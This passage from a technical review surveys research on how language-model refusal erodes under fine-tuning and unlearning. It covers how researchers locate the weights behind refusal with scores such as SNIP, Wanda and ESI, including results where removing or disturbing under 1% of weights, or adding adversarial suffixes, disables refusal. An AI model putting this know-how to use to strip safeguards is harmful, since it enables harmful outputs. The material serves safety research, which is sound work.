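Tokens with higher scores count for more. In harmful training examples, the original model also receives the harmful answer up to the current token, which makes it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore blends in a second prediction from the original model, made without the user's prompt, and relies on it most near the start of the answer.

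Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the model's ASR was 7.0% before training. After training on news classification, it was 95.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 13.5% with PACT, and task accuracy was 89.9% and 89.1%, respectively. After training on school mathematics, the ASR was 94.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.5% with PACT, which again lowered accuracy by less than one point. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding ASRs on mathematics were 87.0% and 0%.

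How much of this comes from selecting the right tokens? Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one at a time in the news experiment:

| Version | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Penalty on the 50 safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| + weights based on d(v) | 51.5% |
| + prediction made without the prompt | 10.5% |
| + fading that prediction out later in the answer | 13.5% |

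Restricting the penalty to the chosen tokens lowered the ASR by four points, and weighting them by score lowered it by another 17.5. Changing what the model had to match lowered it the most, by 41 points. Safety also stayed fairly stable when the list grew from 50 tokens to 1,600. Running the full method with 50 random tokens would show how much the selection contributes. It is even less clear how much PACT helps against benign erosion, since ordinary fine-tuning on the news data without harmful examples raised the ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%.

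### A copy of refusal outside the model

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of alignment amounts to changing which words come out. They call this part superficial knowledge. To isolate it, they took a base model, froze all its layers, and trained only an addition ΔW to the last matrix W, which turns the final vector h into logits:

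logits = (W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW to imitate the aligned model's probabilities. The layers that relate words to one another stayed as pretraining had left them.

For Llama-2-7B, the base model with ΔW matched the aligned model on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, where the share of the most harmful answers fell from 66% to 0%. It did not match the aligned model in mathematics, where the base model solved 3.7% of the problems, the version with ΔW 14.0%, and the aligned model 23.0%. These results suggest that a base model's final vector already contains the information needed to refuse an openly harmful request, and that only the last step has to change. However, the training and test requests came from the same collection, so the result may not extend to disguised requests.

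Chen and colleagues then used the idea to repair fine-tuned models. Because fine-tuning can change the final vector, they built a version that uses only logits. It takes the model's highest logits and predicts the correction that alignment would have made. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the "obedient agent" examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. Adding the correction lowered the rate to 8% and the MMLU score from 46.6% to 45.6%. For the model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the correction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 5%.

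The correction keeps a copy of refusal outside the model, where fine-tuning cannot erode it, so nobody has to find refusal inside the model to protect it. A developer would still need to check that the correction doesn't impair the skill the fine-tuning taught, which MMLU does not measure. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also leave the correction off.

### What survives inside the model

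Guo and colleagues looked for surviving traces of refusal with the logit lens, a technique that treats the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. At the position where the answer begins, they took the vector h after layer ℓ, normalised it, and converted it into logits with the model's own last matrix W:

z = W × norm(h)

They then subtracted the highest logit in a list of compliance words from the highest logit in a list of refusal words. If this margin is positive, a refusal word has the higher logit at that layer.

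In the aligned model, the copy trained with 10,000 extra refusals, refusal grew stronger through the late layers, and by the end refusal words had higher logits than compliance words. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the logits of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so refusal never overtook compliance. Fine-tuning seems to have outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it. However, the logit lens is only observational, and applying the model's last matrix to earlier layers can give misleading results.

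In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still recognize harm after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They used LoRA to train six aligned models from four families on 5 to 100 such examples. After training on 100 examples, every model went from explicitly refusing more than 90% of AdvBench requests to explicitly refusing almost none.

Before the damage, a probe was trained on each aligned model to tell 200 harmful prompts from 200 benign ones. The probe was then frozen and applied to the damaged model. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 100 examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across models, layers and repeated runs. A classifier that used only which words the prompts contained reached about 0.84, and the frozen probe beat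 it in 67 of 72 cases.

The probe's yes-or-no classifications were much worse, with accuracy of at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that before fine-tuning, harmful prompts scored about 3 and benign ones about 1, with the threshold at 2. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts still score higher than benign ones, but the probe classifies all of them as benign. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most where the scores had shifted most. Resetting the threshold using only benign prompts often improved accuracy, but lowered it in some cases.

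These first tests reused the probe's training prompts. On new prompts, the frozen probe for Llama-3.1-8B still reached an AUROC between 0.824 and 0.942, and a new threshold raised its average accuracy from 60% to 71%.

If a probe still separates harmful from benign prompts after fine-tuning, the model can still tell them apart, but this doesn't show that anything safety training added is still there. In their most important control, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on three base models that had never been through alignment, and it separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944. On the aligned versions, it reached 0.946 to 0.976. Nearly all of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, before the models have learned to refuse.

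### Where patching restores refusal

To find out which layers cause the change, Guo and colleagues patched one layer at a time, with the aligned model as the donor and its fine-tuned copy as the recipient. They scored each patch by how much of the gap in the refusal margin it closed:

effect = (margin after the patch − recipient's margin) / (donor's margin − recipient's margin)

Patching the aligned model's state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin. The reverse patch made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

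The patch result does not show which layer fine-tuning damaged. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 5, that layer's faulty output would pass through the later layers and produce a final state that favours compliance. Replacing that state with the aligned model's would still restore refusal, because the aligned model's final state already includes the work of its own intact layer 5. After the last layer, the model only normalises the vector and converts it into logits. If fine-tuning had left those two steps unchanged, the patch would restore 100% no matter which layer was at fault. The missing 3.1% reflects changes in the conversion to logits and is not evidence about the layers before it. The reverse patch has the same weakness.

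Patches at earlier layers are more informative. If patching in the aligned model's state after layer 25 fails to restore refusal, changes in later layers may be enough to break it. Guo and colleagues found that the effect of patching grew with depth and was largest at the end, and their measurements of Fisher information also point to the last layers. But they patched only the position where the answer begins. Later layers at that position still attend to the other prompt tokens, whose activations came from the fine-tuned model. An early patch could therefore fail because fine-tuning damaged the earlier layers' output at those other positions.

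Lee and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call lockstep patching. They run both models on the same tokens and replace the damaged model's whole state at one layer with the other model's, for every token in the prompt and the response. They use the last-layer patch only as an upper bound on what any patch could achieve, and look for the shallowest tested layer that restores at least half as much refusal as that patch.

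Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts, compared with 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18. Across the six models, the transition came between 47% and 81% of the way through the network. States copied from a benign prompt restored almost no refusals, so the effect depended on what the aligned model had computed about the harmful request.

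The success at layer 15 means the layers above it can still produce refusals when they receive the right input, even though fine-tuning changed them too. The failure at layer 12 means the changes above layer 12 are enough to break refusal. Neither result rules out the possibility that changes in the layers below would also have broken refusal on their own. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method sets only an upper limit on where the damage is.

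Both studies patched versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but the results of one point to the last layer and those of the other to the middle. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement, because Guo and colleagues changed all the weights using benign data, while Lee and colleagues changed only the attention weights using harmful data. The studies also copied different activity and measured different things, a margin between two words in one and complete refusals in the other. Even with the same model and method, the transition moved from about 38% of Llama's depth after training on five harmful examples to 53% after 100. Patching therefore locates the damage from a particular round of fine-tuning, and another round can cause damage elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, refusal still disappeared.

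## What unlearning removes besides its target

Unlearning deliberately removes something from a model, such as knowledge of biological weapons or the text of a copyrighted book, whereas fine-tuning weakens refusal by accident. The hard part of unlearning is preserving the model's other knowledge and abilities.

### Forget sets and retain sets

A developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what should go, and the retain set contains examples of what should stay. A simple method trains on both at once:

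total loss = λ × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

Training lowers the total loss, which makes the retain examples more probable and the forget examples less probable, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the retain term, the method is called gradient ascent. It tends to wreck the model because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it.

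Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler. It tracks the ratio r between the current probability of a forget answer and its original probability:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r is 1 and NPO's updates are as strong as those of gradient ascent. With β = 1, they are less than a fifth as strong once the answer has become ten times less probable. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead targets the model's internal activations, training it to produce random noise at a chosen layer whenever it reads hazardous text.

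Choosing a retain set is also a way to select what to protect, using examples instead of weights. The developer doesn't need to know where the knowledge is stored in the model, but the protection may not reach far beyond the examples. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Training only has to make "Paris" less likely, and damaging the model's representation of "capital" is one way to do that.

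In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this spread for hazardous biology. They took topics from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and generated about 353,000 new questions on Wikipedia articles ranging from closely related to barely connected. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the target and less on more distant topics. Earlier evaluations found that the same methods did little harm on MMLU, the general exam, but MMLU contains few questions close to the target, so it misses most of the damage.

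The wording around a question matters as well. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question in front of an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the answer to the second. These are their results for Zephyr-7B, where guessing earns 25%:

| Model | WMDP biology (lower means more forgotten) | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
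| Gradient ascent | 27.3% | 27.0% | 25.6% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

MMLU alone does not reveal the damage to the RMU model. The model could name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but after a preface containing words such as "biosecurity" it answered "This is a saaaa". RA² moves the activity for hazardous text towards the nearest activity recorded on retain text, instead of towards noise. When Ling and colleagues reversed that direction, MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.1%, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell to 24.0%.

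Several studies conclude that the retain set needs better examples. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that unlearning does the most damage to retain examples that produce internal activity similar to the forget set's, and samples those examples more often during training. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports that no single kind of neighbouring example is enough. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that an existing test hides over-forgetting because it checks retention on the same examples used in training.

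These studies focus on preserving knowledge. Preserving refusal requires separate examples of it, which a retain set may not include. Ling and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which does not train a model to decline requests.

### Unlearning refusals in one domain

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can remove refusals in one domain and keep them elsewhere. A developer might want this for a medical chatbot, which has to answer questions that a general assistant declines. They applied NPO to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a forget set of prompts from either cybersecurity or physical safety, paired with the model's own refusals. A judge model then scored refusals in seven domains. For bias and toxicity, it counted any answer that was not biased or toxic as a refusal.

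Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly narrow effects. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% in cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% in physical safety, but by less than seven percentage points in every other domain. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 93% to 10% in cybersecurity and from 98% to 91% in physical safety.

Unlearning physical-safety refusals did much more damage. The three numbers in each cell are the refusal rates before unlearning, after it, and after unlearning with added retain data:

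| Domain | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0% → 36.6% → 40.9% | 98.0% → 18.3% → 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% → 10.0% → 69.5% | 93.0% → 13.0% → 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% → 56.5% | 100% → 62.0% → 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% → 96.5% → 94.0% | 100% → 71.0% → 83.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% → 16.7% → 26.0% | 41.7% → 33.3% → 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% → 9.5% → 18.0% | 32.0% → 25.0% → 25.0% |
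| Sensitive content | 22.8% → 16.7% → 33.3% | 35.0% → 7.0% → 12.3% |

In Mistral, refusals in cybersecurity, a non-target domain, fell further relative to their starting level than refusals in some of the runs' target domains. A developer who monitored only general ability would have noticed almost no change, because MMLU scores fell by only 1.1 points in Mistral and 0.2 in Qwen. These drops were small partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose checkpoints that kept MMLU stable.

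The added retain data contained refusals from the other domains in equal shares, plus harmless Alpaca examples. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that such data can largely restore alignment, as it did for cybersecurity in Mistral. However, bias recovered only 17 of the 57 points it had lost, and most other domains recovered less than half of their loss. The loss function may be part of the problem. When they trained the models on compliant answers instead of using NPO, retain data raised Mistral's bias score from 45% to 96%. Because the retain set covered the domains they tested, the experiment can't show what happens to a domain that a developer forgets to include.

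To explain why the damage spread, Mushtaq and colleagues used 200 prompts to compute a direction for each target concept from Mistral's activity at layer 5, then compared it with the activity for prompts from other domains. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to physical-safety prompts, and the physical-safety direction was similar to prompts from every domain. The damage followed the same pattern, but this is a correlation across two concepts, and nobody tested whether changing the similarity changes the damage.

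Shared wording could also explain part of the spread. If refusals in every domain open with "I'm sorry", making those words less probable in one domain would reduce them in the others. Shared wording can't explain all of it, because the bias score, which also counted answers such as "it is unclear", collapsed too. One of Qwen's answers also suggests that a model can lose its usual refusal wording without becoming disposed to comply. After LoRA unlearning, it answered a question about putting a fork in a wall socket with the text of a "403 Forbidden" web page, neither refusing in ordinary sentences nor recommending the fork. Qwen complied only after Mushtaq and colleagues trained all of its weights.

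The evidence on unlearning is more limited than the evidence on fine-tuning. Researchers have measured erosion after fine-tuning in many models, with many kinds of data, and have traced it through the layers. The finding that the loss of refusals spreads after unlearning comes from an experiment that targeted refusals in two domains, using two models of about seven billion parameters. Studies that remove hazardous knowledge mostly test models with multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether a model still refuses.

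### Forgetting a hazard and recognising one

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing hazardous knowledge can itself make a model less safe. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to notice one in the code it is writing. Knowledge that some people could use to do harm is often knowledge that others need. A model may also rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge left in it, but removing those pieces damages its ability to do ordinary chemistry or programming. The paper does not test these arguments with experiments of its own.

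Unlearning hazardous chemistry can also remove safety advice. A welder might ask a model whether it is safe to weld parts just cleaned with a chlorinated solvent. It isn't, because heat can turn the solvent's vapour into phosgene, a poisonous gas. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) quotes a WMDP question about the concentration at which prolonged exposure to phosgene becomes dangerous. A developer might put material like this in the forget set to keep it from a poisoner, but the welder needs it as a warning. If the unlearning works, the model may tell the welder to go ahead. Counting refusals would not reveal this error, because the welder's question is harmless and the model should answer it.

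The developer could add solvent-safety advice to the retain set, but the forget and retain sets would then contain the same facts, and training would push the model both to forget and to keep them. *GRACE* (2026), which uses gradients to select examples for both sets, acknowledges that gradients can be used to find relevant examples but not to determine whether the model should forget or keep them. A person still has to decide whether keeping the safety advice is worth the risk.

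Later work only partly resolves the concerns of Barez and colleagues. Rinberg and colleagues accept that some damage to neighbouring knowledge is unavoidable, because hazardous knowledge is built partly from harmless pieces. They also found that accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about closely related topics. This suggests that the blind spots may be smaller than feared, but also that less hazardous knowledge was removed than the WMDP score implies. RA² reduces the damage to answers to harmless questions asked in a hazardous context. However, Ling and colleagues count an answer as harmless only if it neither conveys the removed knowledge nor helps anyone infer it, which excludes the welder's case.

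*SoSBench* comes closest to testing for blind spots. Its 3,000 requests are meant to look innocent to a layperson and harmful to an expert, so a model needs some scientific knowledge to recognize the harm. In a pilot study of five models, most safe answers came from models that reported knowing the subject, and few from models that reported not knowing it.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two models before and after RMU removed hazardous knowledge. In Mixtral-8x7B, the share of answers that broke safety policy fell from 79.2% to 57.2% in biology but only from 67.0% to 65.8% in chemistry, and the MMLU score fell by about a point. In Zephyr-7B, the share in chemistry rose from 75.0% to 77.8%. With 500 requests per subject, that rise could easily be chance, though a blind spot would also produce one. Both models answered most of the harmful requests before unlearning, so they had little ability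 to recognise hazards that unlearning could remove. A model that reliably refuses such requests would be a better test.

### Choosing what to spare

Training on a retain set repairs damage as unlearning causes it. The CIR paper argues that this is slow and uses a lot of compute, and that avoiding the damage is better. Some methods therefore restrict which weights unlearning may change.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, call their method CKU. It scores the weights in the MLP layers on Alpaca:

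importance = average of |weight × gradient of the loss|

CKU ranks the neurons in each layer by these scores and freezes the top 80%. It then runs gradient ascent on harmful answers, updating only the remaining neurons. Training stops lowering the probability of harmful answers once it is low enough.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7b-Chat with AutoDAN, an automatic method for writing jailbreak prompts, on harmful requests that they had not used in training. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 27.1% to 12.7%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed, from 57.54% to 57.51%. But choosing the right neurons contributed little. When the researchers froze a random selection instead, the ASR under another attack was 2.16%, compared with 1.20% for the ranked selection, and accuracy was 57.42%, compared with 57.85%. Random selection left accuracy only about a tenth of a point below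 the original model's, though Li, Shi and colleagues describe the loss of utility as considerable.

CKU selects for usefulness on Alpaca, which consists of ordinary instructions, so a neuron that matters only for refusing would probably score low and remain free to change. Safety improves because the training makes harmful answers less probable, even though CKU does not protect the neurons behind refusal.

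Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, add a second restriction. They argue that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it, by recruiting weights that had no part in a harmful answer to suppress it. Later training can disable these suppressors, and the answer returns. Their method, FDCU, multiplies each proposed weight change by two factors:

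- 1 / (1 + 50f), where f is the weight's normalised Fisher information on harmless data, so weights that matter for ordinary abilities move less
- 1 / (1 + 20h), where h is 1 if the weight does not promote the harmful answer and 0 if it does

To find the weights that promote the harmful answer, FDCU multiplies each weight by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. A positive product means the weight promotes the answer. FDCU applies at most 1/21 of the proposed change to any weight that does not promote it.

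On WMDP biology, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 31.9% after FDCU and 32.5% after retraining on a fifth of the forget set. With gradient ascent, the score went from 37.6% back up to 52.4%. In a separate test with jailbreak prompts, the refusal rates were:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 79.6% | 70.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 86.9% | 78.6% |
| CKU | 93.5% | 80.3% |
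| CIR | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| FDCU | 93.9% | 91.7% |

The lead over CIR is tiny, and on Qwen2.5-3B CIR had a slightly higher refusal rate after retraining (89.5% against 88.6%). The evidence that selection matters is stronger here than for CKU. On the same model, removing the restriction on suppressors lowered the refusal rate after retraining from 88.6% to 81.2%, and selecting at random lowered it to 79.6%. But the retraining data came from the forget set, so the test measures whether removed material returns. It doesn't measure how well refusal survives a customer's ordinary fine-tuning, or whether unlearning in one domain has weakened refusals in another.

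## Scoring individual weights

Llama-2-7b-Chat has about seven billion weights, far too many to remove one at a time. So researchers give every weight a score, using a small set of harmful prompts paired with refusals, and then remove or disturb the highest-scoring weights together to see whether the model stops refusing. Most of these scores come from pruning, which deletes low-scoring weights so that a network takes less compute to run. Safety researchers treat the high-scoring weights as the ones that refusal may depend on.

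### SNIP

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) proposed a score for pruning a network before training. It multiplies each weight w by an imaginary switch c, which is 1 when the weight is on and 0 when it is off. A weight matters if turning it off greatly changes the loss L, the network's error on the data. Testing every switch would take a separate run for each weight, but the slope of the loss with respect to c at c = 1 estimates the change for all weights after one forward and one backward pass. This slope equals the weight times its gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases.

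Wei and colleagues apply the score to refusals. For a harmful prompt x with a refusal y, they use

- L = −log p(y|x)
- SNIP score of w = average of |w × ∂L/∂w| over the safety dataset

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that refusal. Suppose w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2. Setting w to zero changes it by −0.5, so the loss rises by about 0.1 and the refusal becomes about 10% less probable.

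The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero. It also treats each weight separately, so two weights that can stand in for each other may both get low scores even though removing them together would stop the refusal. Using the score on a trained model creates another problem. Lee and colleagues designed it for untrained networks, whose starting weights they could choose to keep the gradients informative. When a chat model is almost certain of the next word of a refusal, both the loss on that word and its slope are close to zero. Words the model is less sure of then contribute more to the score, though they may only be matters of phrasing. Wei and colleagues partly checked this by shortening the refusals to their openings, such as "I am sorry". Removing the weights selected from these shortened refusals gave similar results.

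The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so a weight that supports a refusal can score as high as one that works against it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the sign. Like FDCU, they looked for weights that promote harmful answers, which have a negative w × ∂L/∂w when L is computed on harmful answers instead of refusals. Removing weights with negative products made the models safer, while removing those with positive products made them more harmful. The sign is therefore essential for deletion, but it matters less for protection, because fine-tuning can push a weight in either direction.

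### Wanda

Wanda needs no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from a neuron with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2, an engineer who prunes by size removes w₁. But if x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 1, then w₁ contributes 100 to the output and w₂ only 2. Large language models really do have such uneven inputs, since a few entries in their internal vectors are about 100 times larger than the rest. The score therefore multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

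score of W_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i of a layer. ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the data. Sun and colleagues then compare weights only within a row of the matrix, where all the weights feed the same output. When they removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B this way, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2%. Removing half by size alone reduced it to 51.1%.

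For safety, Wei and colleagues record the inputs while the model processes refusals, using only the response tokens. The score measures how much each weight contributes to its layer's immediate output, but not what later layers do with that output. A weight that contributes to grammar in every sentence will also score high on refusals. Comparing weights within rows is another limitation here, because it selects the same share of weights from every row, including rows that may have nothing to do with refusing.

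### Set difference, worked by hand

Set difference, the subtraction of the utility list from the safety list, is meant to remove the grammar weights. Take a row with four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Input norm on safety data | 8 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Wanda score for safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input norm on utility data | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
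| Wanda score for utility | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 6 |

If each list keeps the top half, the safety list contains weights 1 and 4 and the utility list contains weights 2 and 4. Subtracting the utility list from the safety list leaves only weight 1. Weight 4 has the second-highest safety score in the row, but it is removed because it matters even more for ordinary text.

The result depends on the cut-off for each list. If the utility list kept only the top quarter, it would contain just weight 2, and weight 4 would stay in the selection. Wei and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1% to 90% for both lists and found that 3% to 9% worked best. They used SNIP scores in this search because SNIP had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials.

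In their results, set difference selected 2.41% of the weights when both lists were at 5%, so roughly half of the top safety weights were, like weight 4, also on the utility list. Two unrelated lists of that length would share only about 5% of their members. The overlap was smaller in the MLP layers than in the attention layers.

### ActSVD and orthogonal projection

Refusal may also depend on a combination of many weights, none of which stands out. ActSVD, which Wei and colleagues devised, looks for such combinations. Let X contain a layer's inputs for all the response tokens in the refusals, so that WX contains its outputs. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of WX finds the direction that accounts for as much of the outputs as possible, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the matrix U has the first r directions as its columns, then

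Π = UUᵀ

is a projection, which keeps the part of any output that lies along these directions and discards the rest. (Uᵀ is U with rows and columns swapped.) Of all the matrices whose outputs are confined to r directions, ΠW comes closest to reproducing the layer's original outputs on refusals.

Orthogonal projection does for directions what set difference does for weights. With Π_s computed on refusals and Π_u on ordinary answers, the part to remove is

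ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Reading from right to left, the formula takes the layer's output, keeps the part along the safety directions, and then deletes whatever lies along the utility directions.

Suppose a layer has only two outputs, the top safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the top utility direction is (1, 0). For the output vector (1, 2), the safety part is (1.32, 1.76). Removing the component along the utility direction leaves (0, 1.76). The selection loses the 1.32 just as it lost weight 4, although here the shared part shrinks gradually instead of being removed all at once.

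### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues make two objections to the older scores. The probability of one particular refusal is a poor stand-in for safety, since a model can refuse in many ways. And the size of a weight is a poor guide to how far later training will move it. Their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) changes both parts of the formula:

ESI of w = |σ(w) × ∂S/∂w|

S is the model's average safety on harmful prompts, as scored by a judge model, and σ(w) is a standard deviation. A single weight has only one value in a given model, so the standard deviation must be taken over a group of weights, such as the matrix it belongs to.

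ESI's scaling can reverse SNIP's ranking of two weights. Suppose a matrix has a spread of 0.02, and one of its weights is 0.001 with a gradient of 5, while another is 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5. SNIP multiplies each gradient by the weight's size, which gives 0.005 and 0.05, so the second weight ranks higher. ESI multiplies by the spread instead, which gives 0.1 and 0.01, so the first ranks higher. Deleting a weight that is almost zero does little, but pushing it away from zero may do a lot. ESI fits the developer's problem better because fine-tuning pushes weights and rarely deletes them.

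The gradient of S is hard to compute because the answers are sampled text. At each step the model picks one token. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves that choice as it was, and occasionally flips it to another word, so the judge's verdict either stays put or jumps. There is no slope to follow. Qi, Wu and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which replaces each chosen token with a blend:

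ỹ = softmax((l + g) / τ)

Here l is the list of logits, g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and softmax turns the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. Picking the token with the largest l + g would be the same as sampling from the model. Lowering the temperature τ brings the blend closer to such a pick. If the only tokens are "I", with l + g = 2, and "Sure", with l + g = 1, then τ = 1 gives a blend of 73% "I" and 27% "Sure", and τ = 0.25 gives 98% and 2%. The second blend is nearly a single token, but its proportions still change smoothly when a weight changes.

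The judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, then reads the blends instead of words. If its vocabulary differs from the tested model's, a matrix M of ones and zeros matches the tokens that are spelled the same in both. A token without a counterpart is lost. The full gradient multiplies three effects and averages them over N sampled answers:

∂S/∂w ≈ average of (effect of the judge's input on its verdict) × M × (effect of w on the blend)

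Because the method uses whatever the model itself writes, it needs no dataset of refusals and also works on base models.

### Removing the weights from Llama-2

Wei and colleagues tested their selections by setting the chosen weights to zero in Llama-2-7b-Chat and giving it 100 harmful requests. They repeated the test with adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusal. Some of their set-difference results were:

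| Weights removed | ASR, plain requests | ASR, with suffixes | Accuracy on six ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 0.53 |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |

The intact model answered almost none of the plain requests and had an accuracy of 0.58. With less than 1% of its weights removed, it still looked safe on plain requests, and the damage showed only when suffixes were added.

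The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 is a larger loss than Wei and colleagues suggest when they describe utility as mostly maintained. Three of the six tasks offer two options and three offer four, so random guessing would score about 0.38, and the fall removes around a third of the model's accuracy above that level. In the attempt without set difference, accuracy dropped to about 0.35. That model was guessing, so its failure to refuse is no evidence that the removed weights had anything to do with safety in particular.

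Removing directions separated safety from utility more cleanly. After the top 96 utility directions were set aside, removing six of the 4,096 directions in each matrix raised the ASR on plain requests to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. Without setting those aside, removing only the top safety direction cut accuracy to 0.38. The larger Llama-2-13b-Chat was more resistant. Four of its five best settings kept accuracy at 0.60 or above but reached an ASR of only 30% to 41% on plain requests. The fifth reached 91% but lowered accuracy to 0.52.

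Selecting attention heads by the accuracy of their probes worked less well than set difference. Even the worst of the 1,024 probes was 78% accurate, so nearly every head carries information about harm, and ranking heads by accuracy does little to identify the ones refusal depends on. The comparison isn't quite fair to probes, though, because removing a head deletes all its weights, including useful ones, while set difference can select individual weights.

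A comparison with a random selection of the same size is also missing. Orgad and colleagues made this comparison for their signed version of the method, which they used to remove the weights behind harmful answers in newer Llama and Qwen models. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. Removing random weights that matched the selected ones in number and size within every matrix affected neither harmfulness nor ordinary ability. Removing the weights that ranked just below the selection reduced harmfulness, but by less.

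To check whether the method would find a separable set for any behaviour, they also removed weights that scored high for answering trivia questions. The models' ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in step with their factual accuracy, so the method did not find a separable set for trivia. Separability therefore seems to be at least partly a property of the behaviour, and not only of the procedure.

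### Disturbing the weights that ESI selects

Qi, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the selected weights instead of deleting them. They computed the scores on prompts from AdvBench and tested on the 400 text requests in HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Only answers that complied fully counted as successful attacks, so a model that produced gibberish would not have counted as unsafe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.3%.

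| Score used to choose the weights | 0.1% disturbed | 1% disturbed | 5% disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 15.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 26.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Wanda | 27.5% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| SNIP | 28.2% | 37.6% | 47.8% |
| ESI | 42.4% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

Disturbing the 0.1% of weights selected by ESI did more damage than disturbing the 1% selected by any rival score. Selecting by ESI also did the most damage in the larger models. With 1% disturbed, the ASR of Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 16.2% to 56.3%, against 42.8% for SNIP, and that of Qwen3-235B rose from 9.1% to 33.1%, against 15.4%. Replacing Llama Guard with another judge when computing the scores barely changed the outcome for Llama-3-8B (59.3% instead of 59.1%).

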